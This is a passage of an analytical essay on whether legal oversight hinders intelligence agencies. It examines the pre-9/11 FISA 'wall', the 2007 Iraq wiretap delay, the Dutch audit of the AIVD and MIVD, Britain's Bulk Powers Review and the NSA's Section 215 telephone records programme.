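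The agents had already opened an intelligence case. A unit chief at headquarters told them that the evidence for a criminal warrant was weak and that a failed attempt would hurt their chance of getting a FISA warrant, so they chose FISA. They then had to tie Moussaoui to a foreign power, which could be a terrorist group. French officials linked him to Ibn Khattab, a rebel commander in Chechnya, but headquarters wanted a "recognized" foreign power, one the government had already presented to the court. Headquarters dropped the request in late August without consulting the review office. The agents were arranging to deport Moussaoui to France, where authorities might search his belongings, when the September 11 attacks took place. The agents got a criminal warrant that same day.

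The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General did not think that the FBI would certainly have obtained a warrant. The head of the review office told investigators that the case for one was "not a slam dunk". But the Inspector General's office called the narrow reading of FISA's "purpose" a severe impediment, because it kept the agents from consulting the prosecutor best placed to judge their evidence. It also found problems that no rule had caused. Headquarters staff weighed each suspicious fact separately instead of asking what the facts suggested together. They consulted four FBI lawyers orally, and none of the four read the file. A headquarters analyst printed a memo from the Phoenix office warning that bin Laden might be sending people to American flight schools, but showed it to nobody. Three of the lawyers said that the memo would have changed their response.

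The wall is an even weaker explanation for what happened after headquarters gave up on FISA, because approaching a prosecutor could no longer endanger a FISA application. Yet nobody suggested a criminal warrant again. Investigators asked five of the people involved why not, and three didn't know.

### The search for Mihdhar

In January 2000 Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, two of the future September 11 hijackers, met other al-Qaeda suspects in Kuala Lumpur. The NSA had picked up some of their travel plans, and the CIA had photographs of the gathering. Both men then flew to the United States. On 11 June 2001 an FBI analyst showed three of the photographs to agents in New York who were investigating the Cole bombing. The agents asked why anyone had been following these people. The analyst knew part of the answer from NSA reports that carried a warning restricting who could see them, and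 she told the agents that she couldn't share it because of "the wall". A CIA analyst in the room knew much more, and his information carried no such warning, but he did not think it was his role to volunteer it.

On 22 August the FBI analyst learned that Mihdhar had re-entered the country in July. Six days later she asked the New York office to find him, and a supervisor forwarded her request to the Cole investigators. One of them wanted to put criminal agents on the search. The analyst told him to destroy his copy of the request and later, after speaking to an FBI lawyer, wrote that only intelligence agents could take part. He replied that "someday someone will die". The search remained with intelligence agents, and on 11 September Mihdhar and Hazmi helped to hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

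Grewe concludes that the criminal agent faced no legal barrier. None of the information came from a FISA wiretap, and the 1995 procedures did not apply to it. He could have searched for Mihdhar under the Cole case, which was already open. At the analyst's request, the NSA had agreed to let her share its reports with criminal agents, but she didn't tell him. The lawyer later denied advising that the agent could not attend an interview.

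| Episode | What FISA forbade | What procedures or warnings forbade | What staff wrongly believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moussaoui's laptop | A FISA search without probable cause that he was a foreign power's agent | Going to the local prosecutor without the Criminal Division's permission | The foreign power had to be one the court already knew, and the review office had to approve the contact |
| New York meeting, June 2001 | Nothing | Passing on the NSA reports without asking | The wall ruled out an answer |
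| Search for Mihdhar, August 2001 | Nothing | Nothing, once the NSA had agreed | Criminal agents could not join the search |

John Ashcroft, attorney general during the September 11 attacks, testified in 2004 that 1995 Justice Department documents had caused the failures of the summer of 2001. Grewe calls this inaccurate, and her monograph, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, concludes that there was "no legal reason" for withholding the information.

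That verdict is right about August 2001, but the wall did have a basis in law as courts then understood it. The Congressional Research Service's *Sharing Law Enforcement and Intelligence Information* traces the wall to statutes, which regulations, Justice Department policies and judges then reinforced. In 2002 the FISA Court's appeals court, sitting for the first time, ruled that neither FISA nor the Constitution had ever required the wall, but officials in 2000 had in practice to treat the stricter reading as law. The FISA Court had earlier rejected part of the government's plan to take the wall down, even though Congress had already loosened the statute. Grewe therefore doubts that the Justice Department could have won real reform before the attacks.

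### Was caution the rational choice?

Stewart Baker draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same events. Baker was the NSA's top lawyer in the early 1990s and later a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, and he says he once supported a wall himself. In a book excerpt on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, he accepts that the attack on the 1995 documents was a bit unfair and blames the FISA Court for turning the Justice Department's guidelines into court orders. The Justice Department needed its al-Qaeda wiretaps, so it had to accept the court's terms. An appeal would have been risky, and the review office controlled all appearances before the court and didn't want one.

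Baker then describes how the court enforced the wall. When it barred the FBI supervisor in 2001, its presiding judge, Royce Lamberth, took the view that it "didn't really matter" whether the false statements were deliberate. The FBI's director begged Lamberth to relent, but he refused. Other agents concluded that breaching the wall was the surest way to end a career. They checked every application so many times that they missed deadlines, and as many as twenty al-Qaeda wiretap orders reportedly lapsed in the year before August 2001. When the Cole investigator asked to join the search, the analyst and the lawyers took the safe course and refused. In Baker's account, they misread the rules because they risked punishment by the court for sharing too much and none for sharing too little.

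This incentive can be strong. Suppose an analyst is 95% sure the law allows her to share a report. If she shares it and is wrong, she loses her career, which she counts as a loss of 100. If she withholds it, she expects only some trouble with colleagues, a loss of 1. Sharing then has an expected loss of 5, so she withholds the report, and she would do the same unless she were more than 99% sure. Out of a hundred such reports, she shares none, although the law forbids her to share only five.

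Much of the record supports Baker. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General reported that witnesses described a "climate of fear" in the FBI's international terrorism section. The review office's deputy head said agents had let FISA orders expire because they were afraid of being investigated or barred. In June 2001 the supervisor who later handled the Moussaoui request emailed a Minneapolis agent a warning about another case: "There are a few folks looking for scalps these days." Yet he told investigators that the disciplinary inquiry had not much affected his work, and his unit chief denied that it had made anyone more hesitant. The inspector general's staff did not fully believe them, and the supervisor's email suggests the staff were right.

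The timing is harder for Baker to explain. Agents had largely stopped talking to prosecutors by 1997, three years before the court demanded its first signed form, and the NSA had put its warning on bin Laden reports in December 1999. The court's punishments made the over-compliance worse but can't have started it. Baker could correctly reply that the review office had always tried to guess what the court would tolerate, but the court was more tolerant than agents thought. The head of the review office said the court had approved wiretaps despite extensive contact between agents and prosecutors, as long as the government disclosed the contact and kept to certain safeguards. The court barred the supervisor over an untrue affidavit, and because it hears only the government's side, it has little to rely on except the truth of such sworn statements.

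Fear also doesn't explain the last step, because the analyst could share safely by asking permission and had already done so successfully. After that, confusion about who could do what kept the Cole investigator out of the search. The 9/11 Commission reported that the analyst had marked the request to find Mihdhar "routine", which gave New York thirty days to act on it. The Commission thought a bigger search might have found the two men, but that investigators would have needed luck as well as skill.

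Baker is still right to count over-compliance as a drawback of oversight. When a legislature adopts vague rules and harsh penalties, people are likely to avoid some lawful actions too. But some of this over-compliance may be avoidable. The disciplinary inquiry eventually found no misconduct and blamed most of the errors on the system, including a lack of training and of clear rules about what an application should contain. After 2002, agents and prosecutors could work together while the FISA Court continued to approve wiretaps, so the government could remove the wall without giving up prior approval.

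### Nine and a half hours in 2007

Insurgents south of Baghdad captured three American soldiers on 12 May 2007. Michael McConnell, the director of national intelligence, was then pressing Congress to loosen FISA and complaining that each application took 200 hours of work. In September he told the House Intelligence Committee that getting an emergency order in the case had taken "in the neighborhood of 12 hours". When asked, he confirmed that the agencies had been unable to listen for the 12 hours immediately after the capture. His office then released a timeline, which the Associated Press described in *OK to spy on kidnappers took 9 hours* (2007).

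| Time on 15 May | Event | Time until the next event |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Agencies meet to discuss further surveillance | 2 h 53 min |
| 12:53 | NSA's top lawyer finds the emergency requirements met | 4 h 22 min |
| 17:15 | Review office receives a formal request | 2 h 3 min |
| 19:18 | Attorney general approves | 20 min |
| 19:38 | Surveillance begins | |

The process started more than 86 hours after the capture, as Eggen (2007) pointed out in *Iraq Wiretap Delay Not Quite as Presented*, and other wiretaps in the case were already running. The FISA Court had widened an existing order on 14 May, the day the government asked. On 15 May officials spent the most time debating whether they had probable cause, and nearly two more hours trying to reach Attorney General Alberto Gonzales, who was in Texas. The deputy attorney general had resigned the day before, and the acting attorney general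 had gone home. The statute allowed a fourth official to approve the wiretap, but the Justice Department had not yet changed its own regulations to let him, according to *Bush Administration Bungling Slows Search for Soldiers*, a memo by the House Intelligence Committee's Democratic majority staff.

The administration caused most of the delay in monitoring the Iraqi insurgents, but there is a good argument that the law was also to blame. As McConnell explained in the House Intelligence Committee's *FISA Hearing* (2008), FISA treated a wire inside the United States more strictly than a radio signal. In 1978 most international calls travelled by radio, but by 2007 most went through cables, so a law meant to protect Americans now covered some calls between foreigners abroad. An editorial in The Washington Times (2007) blamed the delay on a FISA Court ruling that the law applied to such calls.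 Without that ruling, the government would not have had to establish probable cause about the insurgents, and surveillance could have begun almost at once.

The legal requirement and officials' handling of the request both contributed to the delay. Had the attorney general approved the request when the NSA's lawyer did, the requirement would have delayed the start by at most about three hours, part of which was spent discussing options. Officials' handling of the request accounted for the other six and a half hours. The requirement also protected no American, and the Democrats who blamed the administration were sponsoring a bill to drop individual warrants for targets abroad. Nobody knows whether an earlier start would have helped. Searchers found one soldier's body in the Euphrates on 23 May, and the other two were still missing when the timeline came out.

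### The CIA's informants

The CIA made its 1995 rules on informants after a scandal in Guatemala, where a colonel on its payroll had been linked to the killing of an American innkeeper and the death of a captured guerrilla married to an American lawyer. The CIA's director, John Deutch, required officers to get approval from headquarters, though not from a court, before recruiting people with a record of human rights abuses or other serious crimes. The requirement mattered for counterterrorism because people who know about terrorist plots often have such records.

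In June 2000 the National Commission on Terrorism, created by Congress, reported that the CIA's 1995 rules had deterred and delayed the recruitment of useful informants. It said the agency had become too averse to risk and relied too much on foreign intelligence services for human sources. The commission wanted the CIA to exempt terrorist informants from the rules and return to its older way of vetting them. The CIA replied that it had never turned down a request to recruit someone of value against terrorism because of the person's bad record.

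The two statements could both be true, since headquarters could have approved every request while officers in the field stopped making the difficult ones. But the panel relied largely on what officers told it, and it gave no count of the informants they had passed over. The CIA formally dropped the rules in July 2002, after Congress told it to.

### What an inquiry leaves out

In each of these cases, an inquiry, or a timeline released because of a political fight, was effective at tracing how the failure happened. Investigators could use records to compare what the analyst believed in August 2001 with what the NSA had already permitted, a comparison that cross-country statistics could not have provided.

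Inquiries are poor evidence of how often legal limits cause harm, because they begin with a failure and work backwards. If fear of the wall made FBI staff withhold a thousand reports and one of them mattered, an inquiry would study that one and find that caution had been fatal. It would find the same if staff had withheld only ten. Commissions also don't study cases where the limits helped, such as a conviction that survived because agents followed the rules on FISA evidence, or an innocent person whom the FBI did not wiretap. Inquiries can also understate the damage. If Baker is right about the lapsed al-Qaeda wiretaps, nobody knows what they would have picked up.

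The three reports from before the attacks all found agents avoiding prosecutors, so the over-compliance was not confined to the bin Laden cases. Two grew out of investigations into campaign finance and into a suspected spy at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, and the third reviewed how the FBI coordinated with prosecutors. The reports measured over-compliance by the contacts that did not take place, but did not establish how much intelligence or how many prosecutions the FBI lost as a result.

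## Audits and estimates of what oversight costs agencies

Inquiries that start from a disaster are a poor guide to how much a rule burdens an agency's routine work. Measuring that burden requires counting the people in a working agency who spend their time on compliance, and few governments have published such a count. The fullest attempt is *Slagkracht AIVD en MIVD* (2021), a report by the Algemene Rekenkamer, the Dutch national audit office, on the country's civilian (AIVD) and military (MIVD) intelligence services. *Slagkracht* means something like "striking power".

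### How the Dutch auditors worked

The Dutch intelligence act of 2017 took effect on 1 May 2018. It introduced the board that must clear wiretaps and hacks in advance. It also requires the services to sort the data they collect with intrusive powers, normally within a year, and to destroy anything irrelevant. They must also assess each foreign partner service in writing before working with it. In 2019 the committee that reviews the services after the fact warned that the new act was taking up a lot of capacity, and in February 2020 the defence minister asked for an audit.

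The auditors accepted only provisionally, because nobody had measured the paperwork under the previous act, from 2002. The services also did not record working hours, because they thought it would be too much of an administrative burden. By September 2020 the auditors had decided they could go ahead anyway.

The Netherlands Court of Audit's auditors worked on site with mostly secret documents and held more than 60 interviews with directors, managers and staff, according to its English summary, *The law forces, time presses, practice compels*. To check the answers, they questioned 18 operational teams (eight civilian, five military and five joint) in fields from terrorism to weapons proliferation. The services reconstructed the staffing figures afterwards at the auditors' request, and the auditors judged them plausible after comparing them with what they had heard.

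So nearly all the evidence comes from people with a stake in the answer. In Dragu's model, an agency objects to a privacy rule whether or not the rule harms security, and these interviews took place while the government was considering changes to the act. The auditors' questionnaire, which they printed, is also slanted toward costs, with repeated questions about what work the new duties had pushed aside and hardly any about benefits. But the auditors could demand files, and they recorded a good deal that was unflattering to the services.

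### A tenth of the staff

In October 2020, ongoing compliance with the requirements that the 2017 act added to those of the 2002 act took up 9% of staff capacity at the AIVD and about 10% at the MIVD. The share was 23% in the AIVD's central staff. These figures exclude one-off work such as the first round of assessments of foreign partners, which occupied the equivalent of 27 full-time AIVD staff for most of 2018.

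A service that loses 10% of its capacity must grow by about 11% to keep the same number of people on its old work. The MIVD could in principle have afforded that, because its budget rose by 27% in 2018–2019 as the threat from abroad grew. But new recruits need security vetting, and the service was about 100 full-time staff below its approved strength, so more money could replace the lost capacity only slowly.

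Most of the ongoing work was handling data after collection. The act did not make clear, for example, whether staff with a file of thousands of telephone numbers had to judge each number separately or could judge the file as a whole. The MIVD did part of the labelling by hand. More than a quarter of the software development capacity in the AIVD's data organisation went to work on the act, which delayed other projects, including one that would have let analysts search all the service's databases at once. Some teams knew that the service had collected material for them but couldn't open it because IT staff were busy making older data comply. The legal time limit for keeping the new material was already running.

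The AIVD's legal department estimated that it spent more than half its capacity on requests for permission. By the service's own analysis, a request for certain intrusive powers took three to six working days longer than under the old act. The board settled 95% of requests in the week they arrived, so part of the delay came from the services' lawyers and managers, who had added their own checks. Permissions usually last three months, and nearly every team began work on the renewal after about six weeks.

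The Algemene Rekenkamer cautions that the percentages are rough. Without a baseline or time records, it could not reliably determine the total extra burden. It also found no clear line between administration and ordinary work, or between one-off and permanent effort. Some of the 9% and 10% is probably overdue work on older obligations, because neither service had proper internal checks on compliance under the 2002 act or the means to meet that act's duty of care over data. But a headcount can also understate the burden, because it omits any investigation that a team decided not to start.

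The auditors looked for such investigations, and their evidence consists of cases. The board refused one team's plan to hack a foreign organisation several times because it was not targeted enough. The team then dropped two similar requests that it expected to fail. In another case, a foreign service reported a specific threat and asked whether the AIVD knew the suspect. The AIVD needed its head's approval to reply, and the suspect was arrested before the approval came. In a joint operation with several countries, the board repeatedly refused to extend a Dutch permission. The Dutch had to suspend their part, and the partner services came to see working with them as risky.

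Some of the work was lost to over-compliance. One team wanted a telephone tap and a hack against a specific threat. When the tap was refused, the service's own lawyers withdrew the request for the hack. The team persuaded them to submit it after all, and the board approved it, but the withdrawal had delayed the hack by a month and a half. Another team made no request for an interesting but not dangerous target who was due to visit the country in a week, because it thought that was too little time to get approval. The services used the act's emergency procedure sparingly, because they wanted the minister and the board to believe them when a case was truly urgent, and because they may have to destroy what they collected if the board later finds that there was no urgency. In 2019–2020, however, the board rejected only 2.9% of the AIVD's emergency requests on that ground.

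The auditors examined how much intelligence the Netherlands lost because of oversight, but they had to keep the answer secret. Many teams said they still delivered what ministries asked for, but only with extra staff. The public evidence includes a rough figure for the cost of compliance but none for the effect on operations.

### Two years without the cable

The services had wanted the 2017 act mainly so they could intercept internet traffic on cables in bulk. The old act had allowed bulk interception only of radio and satellite signals. More than two years after the new act took effect, they had managed only to take samples, which they called snapshots. They took the first snapshots in April 2020, and the auditors' chronology allows a rough division of the time before then.

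| Period | What happened | Months |
|---|---|---|
| May–October 2018 | Services prepare requests, starting in late August | 6 |
| November–December 2018 | Board examines the requests and refuses them as too broad | 2 |
| January 2019 | Services prepare narrower requests for snapshots | 1 |
| February–April 2019 | Board asks three rounds of questions, then approves | 3 |
| May–December 2019 | Engineers build a temporary connection | 8 |
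| January–March 2020 | Faults appear, and the board refuses an extension, then approves a revised one | 3 |

The board caused the delay from November 2018 to April 2019 and perhaps some of the last three months, or between six and nine of the 23 months. The services blame the law for more of the delay, arguing that the board judged them by examples in the act's explanatory notes that were already out of date when officials wrote them. The Algemene Rekenkamer took no position on this. But the AIVD also got little for two years from radio and satellite interception, which had been legal since 2002. It could rarely select usable data, mostly for technical reasons, and only one team benefited, so old computer systems could evidently delay interception without the board's involvement.

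The delay was also a loss only compared with what the services had hoped for, since under the 2002 act they could not have tapped the cables in bulk at all.

### Causes, benefits and a question left open

The Algemene Rekenkamer attributes the loss of striking power to three causes that reinforce one another, none of them dominant. One is rushed preparation. The interior ministry brought in an outside project leader with orders to keep up the pace, and the services concentrated on getting the cable power. Ministers never commissioned a test of whether the act was workable, and parliament never asked for one. After voters rejected the act in an advisory referendum in March 2018, the government added safeguards, again without testing them.

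Another cause is that everyone underestimated the work. Shortly before the act took effect, ministers told parliament that the services could comply from the first day, and the act allowed no transition period. The services received extra money only for cable interception, about €20 million a year, of which €1.6 million paid for the board. At the end of 2019 each also got a one-off €5 million to carry out the act, but spent it on other things. Ministers Ollongren and Bijleveld-Schouten (2021) replied to the auditors in *Bestuurlijke reactie rapport 'Operationele Slagkracht AIVD /MIVD'* that parliament had known about this, and accepted that the services' striking power was under pressure.

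The remaining cause is neglected computer systems. In 2012 a new government ordered the AIVD to cut about a third of its budget. The government halved the cuts within a year and later added money, but the savings had fallen mostly on IT, and programmers the service needed after 2018 had left. The MIVD expected its own digital overhaul to take five to ten years.

Better planning could have avoided much of this, which suggests that the safeguards themselves cost less than 9% or 10%. Supporters of the handicap claim can fairly reply that democracies commonly make rules this way, through a hurried bill, a referendum, last-minute concessions and a budget that someone else sets. If so, estimates of the burden of oversight should include the avoidable costs too.

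The act also improved the services' work. The AIVD's requests to use intrusive powers had been poorly argued, and they got better because the services had to justify each use to outsiders. Both services began to describe their procedures properly and manage their information more carefully, and the auditors credit the act with making them clear old backlogs. Some of this work took operational staff away from investigations, which the auditors call the services' own choice.

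The ministers had acknowledged the loss without calling it undesirable. The auditors replied that they had no view on whether it was acceptable, since that was for the government and parliament to decide. If the politicians thought the loss undesirable, the auditors advised them to act against the administrative burden and have the services record any losses caused by the next change in the law.

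### What the Dutch did next

While the auditors were at work, a committee chaired by Jones-Bos evaluated the act itself and reported in January 2021. It found that the act had largely achieved its purpose and that the services had all the essential powers, but that the act fitted badly with the technology and pace of operations and that key terms were unclear. Nobody had the power to settle disagreements between the services and their supervisors, so some ended in deadlock. The services told the committee that as a result they could not carry out a small but essential part of their investigations. The committee made 57 recommendations, including the creation of an administrative judge to decide disputes.

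Parliament enacted part of this in a temporary act that took effect on 1 July 2024 and will lapse after four years. According to a letter from the TIB (2025), the board that gives prior approval, the services had argued that the 2017 act hindered them and that they needed to move faster, especially in cyber operations. The temporary act covers investigations of countries that run offensive cyber programmes against the Netherlands, chiefly Russia and China. For some steps, it replaces the board's prior approval with binding supervision by the review committee during and after an operation. The services can add a target's new device or account to a running operation without a new request. Ministers can appeal against a ruling to the country's highest administrative court.

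For the first 15 months the services could use only parts of the law, which was meant to speed up work against Russia and China. The review committee had to move offices because of problems with its premises and could not supervise fully until October 2025. The approval board would not clear requests that the committee was unable to supervise. Oversight certainly caused this delay, but a larger budget for the committee might well have prevented it.

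The ministers reviewed the first results in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de ministers van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties en van Defensie* (2025), a letter to the lower house of parliament. The services reported a better view of hostile states and said that adding targets to running operations had made them more effective. But this evidence came from interviews inside the services, which had tried the shortcut for adding targets in only three requests. The ministers concluded that they could not yet say whether the act had achieved its aim. They also complained that the board had taken more than four weeks over a few requests.

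According to the board, refusals take longer to write now that ministers can appeal, because each one has to set out every legal consideration. Only one appeal had reached the court by the end of 2025. The defence minister won it because the board had relied on facts that turned out to be wrong.

According to its annual report, the TIB assessed 4,615 requests for prior approval in 2025, more than twice as many as at the time of the audit. It handled about 96% within a week of the minister's signature and refused 206, or 4.5%. The services revised most of the refused requests and got nearly 70% of all refusals approved on a later attempt, so 1.3% of all requests, about one a week, remained refused. Over a quarter of the refusals of AIVD requests were avoidable, for instance because the request lacked required information. The board partly blames a decision, chiefly at the AIVD, to do less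 legal checking inside the service, which saved on compliance staff but led to more refusals and more work for both sides.

The growth in requests suggests that the board does not keep the services from working, though renewals every three months inflate the count, and it omits any requests that people were afraid to submit. Emergency requests fell from 5.7% of the total in 2023 to 2.9%. Some refusals did constrain operations the services most wanted to carry out. The services often sought to use their powers on people who posed no threat themselves but might have information about a target, and the board accepted this far less often than they wished.

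The intelligence services kept one restriction that the temporary act had lifted. After the referendum, a minister had promised to filter out traffic from streaming and download services such as Netflix and Spotify before anyone could examine it. The temporary act dropped this promise for cyber investigations because hostile hackers use such services. But the intelligence services would have needed two separate collection systems to use the exemption, so they kept filtering everything. In December 2025, the ministers proposed ending this filtering for all investigations. In a June 2026 debate reported by the Tweede Kamer (2026), two members proposed "positive filtering" for investigations under the 2017 act as well, and said that neither supervisor objected. Another motion put to the vote, listed in the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Tijdelijke wet onderzoeken AIVD en MIVD* (2026), called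 for a report every six months on experience with the temporary act.

Meanwhile the board had begun to doubt the value of cable interception, which the auditors had treated as the largest missing gain. In a passage that senators quoted to the government (Eerste Kamer, 2026), the board said that cable interception yielded about as much as a targeted hack in some investigations, but seemed to yield nothing in others, even where other methods made progress. It said the volume of data was still out of proportion to the relevant information produced. In *Vragen van het lid Van Houwelingen (FVD)*, Van Houwelingen (2026) asked the interior minister whether he shared the board's concern. If the board is right, the country probably lost less from the wait between 2018 and 2020 than the services had expected. The services could answer that a new technique needs years to produce results, and that filtering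 had removed some of the useful traffic. The MIVD says in its report for 2025 that the temporary act was almost fully in use by the end of the year, and that the 2017 act still needs revising.

### Two hundred hours for a telephone number

American officials have produced a much more famous estimate with much less work behind it. In August 2007 McConnell, then director of national intelligence, told an El Paso newspaper, "It takes about 200 man hours to do one telephone number" (full interview in Roberts 2007, *Transcript*). He explained that speakers of Urdu, Farsi or Arabic had to stop listening and write down what they knew about a target and why. The application then went through a chain of signatures to the Justice Department and on to the FISA Court. He did not say who had measured the 200 hours.

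The journalist Ryan Singel multiplied the figure by the 2,181 applications that the government filed with the court in 2006, as Technology Liberation Front, a blog hostile to government control of the internet, reported:

2,181 applications × 200 hours = 436,200 hours
436,200 hours ÷ 2,000 hours a year = about 218 full-time staff

Singel doubted that 218 people with top-secret clearances did nothing all year but write applications. The figure of 200 hours per application also looks too high for renewals, which can reuse much of the previous application. And McConnell's testimony that summer was not always careful. He told a Senate committee that the newly loosened law had helped catch terrorism suspects in Germany, then withdrew the statement because the intelligence had come from surveillance under the old law, as the ACLU's *Real Truth About FISA* pointed out.

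Even if the figure was true, it was small. John Negroponte, McConnell's predecessor, put the American intelligence workforce at almost 100,000 in 2006, so 218 people were about 0.2% of it. Technology Liberation Front assumed that each employee cost $200,000 a year, for a total of under $50 million. Twenty times as many applications would still have cost only about 2% of the intelligence budget.

McConnell, however, was worried less about the existing applications than about future ones. The FISA Court's ruling that the law covered foreigners' calls on American cables had taken effect at the end of May, and he put the number of foreign targets in the thousands. At 200 hours per application, covering 3,000 telephone numbers would take 300 full-time staff, or 1,200 if every application had to be redone from scratch four times a year.

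The shortage would also have been worst among staff with particular skills. Suppose that 40 of the 200 hours come from an analyst who understands the language, and that the agency has 400 such analysts. Three thousand applications would then occupy 60 of them full time, or 15% of the group, but only a tiny share of the whole workforce. The Dutch auditors found the same pattern, with the heaviest burden on the lawyers and programmers other teams were waiting for.

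McConnell's own numbers suggest that protecting people inside the United States took little staff time. He said fewer than 100 of them were under surveillance with FISA warrants, according to CBS News' *Spy Chief Shares Surveillance Secrets*. At 200 hours each, that is about ten full-time staff, or 40 with quarterly renewals. His count is hard to reconcile with 2,181 applications in a year, which is one more reason to treat the figures as rough.

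Some of the 200 hours would also have been needed without a court. McConnell told the House Intelligence Committee that several senior officials had to approve each application before the court saw it. At another hearing that month, recorded in the House Judiciary Committee's *Hearing of the House Committee on the Judiciary*, a congressman asked him whether getting his approval and the attorney general's would itself be "significant and substantial" work. An agency that spies without a judge still has to decide whom to spy on, and a careful one writes down why. The court added the time beyond that, which nobody measured, just as nobody had measured the Dutch paperwork before 2018.

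The Dutch 10% and the American 0.2% are compatible because the American figure counts only applications to one court, while the Dutch one includes sorting data, checking compliance and adapting computers. The Dutch evidence suggests that duties after collection take more ongoing staff time than requesting permission. A law that replaced prior approval with later review but kept the duty to sort data would probably leave most of that burden in place.

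### What a ban would cost

A legislature can also ban a method outright, and in 2016 Britain examined the effects of doing so. As Parliament considered the bill that became the Investigatory Powers Act, the Labour opposition demanded an independent check on whether the agencies needed their bulk powers. The government gave the task to David Anderson, a barrister and then the official reviewer of terrorism laws. Anderson's Bulk Powers Review, published that August, covered bulk interception of communications, bulk collection of communications records, large-scale hacking of equipment, and large datasets mostly about people of no interest to the agencies.

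Anderson chose a technical expert, an experienced investigator and another barrister, all with security clearance. They studied about 60 cases supplied by the agencies, along with the intelligence reports behind them and internal papers in which officials assessed the powers. In each case they asked whether the agency could have got the same result by other means, such as a targeted tap or an informant. They found a proven operational case for all the powers except bulk hacking, for which the case was "distinct" but not yet proven. The alternatives were often slower, more dangerous or more intrusive, or did not exist.

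Anderson's method is better than testimony because the team could compare officials' public statements with what they had written to one another. But the agencies chose the cases. A collection of successes can show that a power sometimes works, and even that nothing else would have worked, but it can't show how often the power works or how much effort is wasted. The Dutch board's complaint about cable data is about how often it works, so Anderson and the board could both be right.

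Anderson's review supports the handicap claim on one point. A ban on bulk interception would have deprived the British agencies of intelligence they could not easily have replaced, while a rival service faced no such ban. The review did not examine what burden the bill's safeguards would place on the agencies, and its terms of reference excluded whether the powers were proportionate. Parliament kept the powers and added the double lock. It has since eased the rules for some datasets, partly to help the agencies train AI.

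Germany seems to have no comparable public assessment, although a 2020 Constitutional Court judgment led to some of the strictest rules on foreign surveillance anywhere. The Independent Control Council can inspect the files of the BND, the foreign intelligence service, but its task is to decide whether surveillance is lawful. It does not count the staff needed to comply with the rules or the operations the BND has given up because of them. Former heads of the BND have publicly complained of excessive control, and they may be right, but nobody has published the figures needed to test the complaint.

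## What happened when US surveillance rules changed

The Dutch auditors had no figures from before the 2017 act for comparison. When a rule changes on a known date, an agency's earlier record gives a rough idea of what it would have done without the change. US surveillance law allows three such comparisons. Congress ended the bulk collection of telephone records in 2015, the FBI's searches for Americans' data came under tighter rules between 2021 and 2024, and Section 702 expired in June 2026. Other changes weaken these comparisons. Terrorists move from telephones to encrypted apps, officials change how they count, and a single large investigation can dominate a year's figures.

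### Bulk telephone records

From 2006, several large American telephone companies gave the NSA daily records of their customers' calls under FISA Court orders based on Section 215 of the Patriot Act. The records listed the numbers, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. An analyst with reasonable grounds to link a number to a terrorist group could look up every number it had been in contact with, then those numbers' contacts, then go one step further. PCLOB calculated in January 2014 that if each number had 75 new contacts, the second step would reach 5,625 numbers and the third more than 420,000.

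Edward Snowden's leaks exposed the telephone records programme in June 2013. Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, defended it by telling Congress that the agency's surveillance had helped to disrupt 54 terrorist events around the world. Under questioning that autumn, he agreed that only 13 had any connection to the United States. Most of the 54 involved Section 702, not the telephone records, and Alexander's deputy could name only one case that came close to depending on the records.

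PCLOB had access to classified files, and for each success the agencies cited, it asked whether investigators would have learned the same thing without the telephone records. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made "a concrete difference" to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years they had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab, and PCLOB thought the FBI might have found him without the NSA. Otherwise the records mostly supplied extra leads on people the FBI already knew about, which largely duplicated the bureau's own work, or showed that a foreign plot had no US connection. Three of the five members recommended closing the programme. David Anderson later used much the same method and found a case for most of Britain's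 bulk powers.

In the same month Peter Bergen and three colleagues at New America, a think tank, examined what had started the investigations of 225 people charged with jihadist terrorism since the September 11 attacks, rather than relying on cases the agencies had chosen. Most of the investigations they could trace began with tips, informants or ordinary intelligence work. The telephone records played an identifiable part in at most 1.8% of the cases (four people), and Section 702 in 4.4% (ten people). The true shares may be higher, because they could not tell how the investigation had begun for 62 of the 225 people, and agencies prefer not to reveal the NSA's help in court.

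Officials defended the programme mainly as a fast way to check for an American connection. One search covered several companies and five years of calls, whereas the FBI would have had to ask each company separately. But Bergen's team pointed out that in Moalin's case the FBI waited two months after getting the number before listening to the calls. Officials also argued that the records would have exposed Khalid al-Mihdhar, who had telephoned a known al-Qaeda number in Yemen from San Diego before September 11. PCLOB answered that the NSA was already watching the Yemeni number, so the government could have traced its callers without collecting everybody else's records.

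A better defence treats the programme as insurance. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, wrote that it needed to succeed only once to be invaluable. If it stopped one major attack every ten years on average, there would still be about a 50% chance that it stopped none in seven years, so PCLOB's finding could not rule out that the programme was well worth having. One of the two dissenting members also objected that the majority had given too much weight to foiled plots. However, small leads are more common than foiled plots, and would have shown up within seven years if the programme had been producing them. PCLOB did find leads, but the FBI already had most of them.

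Congress replaced the programme through the USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015. The companies kept the records, and the NSA had to get the FISA Court's approval for each starting number before it could request records up to two steps away. Even so, the NSA collected more than 530 million records from 40 targets in 2017. PCLOB reported in 2020 that the replacement had cost about $100 million between 2015 and 2019 and had led to 15 intelligence reports. Two of them, or one for about every $50 million spent, gave the FBI information it did not have from elsewhere. After one, the bureau looked into a person and took no further action. The other led it to open a foreign intelligence investigation.

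In 2018 the NSA deleted all the records it had collected under the new law, because companies had sent some that it had no right to receive. It stopped using the programme early in 2019, citing its modest intelligence value, its cost and the difficulty of complying with the law. The administration still asked Congress that August to make the authority permanent, in case it proved useful later, but the authority lapsed in March 2020.

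The tighter rule may explain the poor yield after 2015, as may suspects switching from ordinary telephone calls to encrypted apps. Neither explains why the earlier programme, which had no such rule, also produced little. An agency that usually asks for more power gave this one up, which is better evidence of its low value than any outsider's estimate. In September 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that the bulk programme had broken the law. It upheld Moalin's conviction, but found that the classified record did not support the impression officials had given of the programme's role in the case. The 2015 constraint seems to have hindered operations very little, because the tool it removed produced so little. That finding doesn't extend to Section 702, which the same board judged valuable in a second report in July 2014.

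### The fall in FBI searches

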